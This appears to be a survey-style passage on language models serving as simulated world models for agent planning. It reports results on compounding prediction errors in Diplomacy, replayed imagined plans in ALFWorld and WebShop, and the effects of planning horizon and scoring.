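RAP (Reasoning via Planning), an early system from *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), used one language model as both agent and world model. It used tree search to choose which simulated paths to extend, without contact with a real environment. WebDreamer, from *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), applied simulation to websites. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that WebDreamer raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on one set of web tasks from 26 to 37 percent.

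Despite that gain, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, found that GPT-4 was an unreliable simulator when they tested it on recorded state changes in text games.

### Accuracy after five predictions

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors build up in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that all take effect at once. The rules determine the next board exactly, so the researchers could check every prediction.

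They took 500 five-turn stretches from human games. To predict the fifth board, the model received either the real fourth board or its own prediction of that board, which was based on its earlier predictions. The orders were the same in both cases. The table shows how often the model predicted the whole fifth board correctly, with a more lenient score for individual units in brackets.

| World model | Orders it receives | From the real fourth board | From its own predictions |
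|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | All players' | 68.8% (97.9) | 13.2% (94.1) |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | All players' | 57.2% (96.4) | 0.2% (83.4) |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | One player's | 22.4% (86.5) | 0.0% (55.4) |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | One player's | 10.4% (86.6) | 0.0% (53.9) |

The last two columns differ only in the input board, so the gap between them shows compounding error. The fine-tuned model's fall to 13.2 percent is close to the 15 percent expected if five predictions were independent and each was right 68.8 percent of the time. However, most units were still in the right place when the model knew everyone's orders.

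Missing information reduced accuracy more than misapplied rules did. Ni and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on sixteen times as much data, which taught it the rules but not how to predict the other players' orders. On turns in which units move and fight, its accuracy for a single prediction rose from 23.6 to 77.0 percent when it was given all the orders, but only from 1.6 to 1.9 percent when it was given just one player's.

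How much an error in the world model matters depends on the task. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model helps build the world model as a program. On a task called Block, the agent earned about as much reward with an exactly correct program as with the true model, but none with any other program. With inexact programs, 38 percent of its actions changed nothing, compared with 6 percent with exact ones. In Minesweeper, none of the programs was exact, but the agent still scored 0.676 on the easy level, close to the 0.762 it scored with the true model.

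### Plans made in imagination

Researchers can test a plan made entirely inside the model by replaying its actions in the real environment. Ni and colleagues did this with DipNet, a program trained to imitate human Diplomacy players. DipNet played one country for ten turns and succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. It succeeded 65.0 percent of the time when it played in the real game and observed each new board.

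DipNet then played the same games inside GPT-6-Sol, which received only DipNet's orders and had to simulate the other players. DipNet succeeded in 83.6 percent of the simulated games, but in only 39.8 percent when the researchers replayed its orders in the real game. With the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as the world model, the figures were 82.8 and 42.2 percent. When Qwen3-8B received every player's orders, they were 55.6 and 50.6 percent.

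The test isolates prediction errors unusually well. The opponents were also copies of DipNet that always chose the same orders on the same board, so a perfect model would have produced the same games as the real rules. DipNet chose its orders without searching or scoring plans. The shortfall from 65.0 percent therefore comes from the model's predictions, including those about the opponents' orders.

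Imagined plans do much better when the environment has no opponents and the starting state is known. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from each of several text environments. Seven language-model agents then acted either in the real environment or in the world model, and the researchers replayed the world-model actions in the real environment. The table gives averages over the agents, with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the world model.

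| Environment | Next state predicted exactly | Success with real observations | Success of replayed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent cannot observe, such as the contents of a closed drawer. These results show that a language model can keep track of a known world over many steps, but they are weaker evidence about how well an agent can plan when it doesn't know where things are.

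Exact-match accuracy can understate how useful a model is for planning, as the TextWorld results show. At 70.6 percent accuracy per step, ten predictions in a row would all match only about 3 percent of the time, but replayed plans succeeded nearly as often as real play. Many of the mismatches were harmless, and some were only differences in wording.

### Real observations and long tasks

The world model for WebShop had to generate search results for a large and varied catalogue, which it did poorly. Starting the simulation from one real observation, the search results, removed most of the problem. For the GPT-4o agent, the success rate of replayed plans rose from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent of the agent's success rate in the real shop.

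An agent can also act on real observations and simulate only the actions it cannot undo. In WebShop, a purchase ends the episode, so a wrong purchase is a dead end. Li and colleagues had agents simulate each purchase first and buy only if the model predicted success. With at most two checks per episode, all seven agents improved, by 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points. Allowing 50 checks helped GPT-4o further, but GPT-5's gain shrank from 2.3 to 0.5 points.

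Real observations can correct the world model as well as the predicted state. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) follows agents as they learn science tasks in a text environment. As one agent's behaviour changed, the share of exact predictions from a fixed world model fell from 81 to 68 percent. A model that kept learning from new observations stayed at 84 to 86 percent, although each model's figures cover only the situations its own agent reached.

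Agents of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a similar measure, the time a task takes a professional with little prior context. These agents run their code, read the error messages and change course. An agent that fixes a program after twenty failed tests has not predicted the results of those tests, so its success is weak evidence that it could have written out the whole sequence of edits and results in advance. Similarly, DipNet's 65 percent with real boards is a poor indicator of its 40 percent without them.

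### Deeper and wider search

Agents that observe the real result of every action still have to decide how far ahead to simulate. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied the planning horizon from one to four steps on web and desktop tasks. WebDreamer's performance improved at first, then levelled off and declined beyond two steps. R-WoM, which gives the world model relevant passages from software tutorials, improved up to about three steps, then also declined.

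On 87 desktop tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent without simulation succeeded 28.5 percent of the time, WebDreamer 31.2 percent and R-WoM 38.5 percent. Giving the agent R-WoM's tutorials without simulation did not help (27.8 percent). On 113 web tasks, tutorials alone gave 32.8 percent, slightly more than WebDreamer's 31.9 percent, and R-WoM reached 34.6 percent. R-WoM also ranks the simulated paths against one another instead of rating each one alone, so its advantage does not come only from better predictions.

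Mei and colleagues attribute the decline at longer horizons to compounding errors. This is plausible, but they did not measure how accurate the predicted pages were at each depth. In separate tests, language models identified the real next page 77 to 86 percent of the time, and 50 to 65 percent of their complete plans matched a tutorial. These figures cannot be compared directly because the page test had two options, so guessing would score 50 percent, and the plan test involved no predicted pages.

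The decline seems to be common. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that WebDreamer's designers also reported worse results at longer horizons. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) varies the number of imagined steps with the situation and, based on its analyses, attributes much of the improvement to this.

But a short horizon has its own drawback when the planner has no value function to estimate the rewards beyond it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that if a task lasts H steps and the planner looks k steps ahead, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H/(k + 1). The worst case occurs when the important rewards lie just beyond the planner's horizon.

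Considering more actions at each step also helps only if the predictions are good. In Diplomacy, Ni and colleagues used a fine-tuned model to choose among up to ten sets of orders by predicting the board one turn ahead. When the model was given the opponents' orders, the agent captured more centres as the number of options increased, and with ten options it did nearly as well as a planner using the real rules. Without those orders, the agent gained almost nothing. As the number of options rose to 32, the predicted gain of the chosen option kept growing while the real gain did not. The search was finding options whose gains the model overestimated, as also happens with latent planners.

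### Choosing when the outcomes are known

Chen and Chen separated prediction from scoring in ALFWorld by changing only what the scorer read about each action. They tested three language models on 1,590 decisions, each with four options, one of which was impossible. They identified the best option using a conventional planner that had the location of every object. The two larger models also played 134 complete games, simulating one step ahead and receiving a real observation after every action. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model chose the best option and the percentage of games won.

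| What the scorer reads | Llama-8B, choices | Qwen-27B, choices | Gemma-31B, choices | Qwen-27B, games | Gemma-31B, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action alone | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| What the agent last observed there | 64.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| The true next observation | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 88.8 | 77.6 |

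True outcomes improved single choices, but the models' own predictions did not. Llama-8B predicted success for 86 percent of the impossible actions. The larger models made this mistake much less often, but the impossible actions they recognised were mostly ones their scorers already ranked last.

In complete games, the models' own predictions helped about as much as true outcomes, even though they were often wrong. When Qwen-27B predicted that an unvisited place held the object it needed and the agent went there, the object was present only 32 percent of the time. Chen and Chen argue that the predictions work by reminding the agent of what it already knows. This fits the results for Qwen-27B, because repeating an old observation, without predicting anything, produced two thirds of the gain. For Gemma-31B, simulation only made up for a poor scorer. Gemma-31B won 77.6 percent of games when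 it took its preferred action without simulation or scoring.

A higher success rate is weak evidence that a model simulates accurately, and even an exact simulator may not help an agent succeed. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models an exact copy of the environment in which to try out actions. On average over four kinds of task, six models did worse with the copy, one did the same, GPT-5-mini improved by two points, and GPT-5 improved by one. Agents that made more use of the copy succeeded less often, though they may have used it more on harder tasks.

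Some of the harm may come from the published test procedure, in which a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real one does. The models tested are also no newer than GPT-5, so agents of late 2026 may use a simulator better.

Of the four explanations for long-range failure, prediction errors have the strongest support from work on language models, especially errors about information the model has no access to. There is also some evidence that scoring errors contribute. Llama-8B still missed the best option 21 percent of the time when given the true outcomes. Not all of these misses were scoring errors, because the best option sometimes depended on an object that would stay hidden for another step.

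These experiments barely test the view that working plans are too rare to find. Given true outcomes one step ahead, Qwen-27B still lost 11 percent of its games and Gemma-31B lost 22 percent. The agent may never have proposed a good action in those games, or it may have needed to look further ahead. Chen and Chen did not report how often the proposals included a good action, and none of the experiments varies the number of plans that can succeed while holding plan length fixed.

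The experiments also do not test whether planning in larger steps would help. An action such as "go to the desk" already combines many small movements, which may be one reason plans in ALFWorld transfer so well. To find out, researchers would have to give the same language model the same task in small steps and in large steps.
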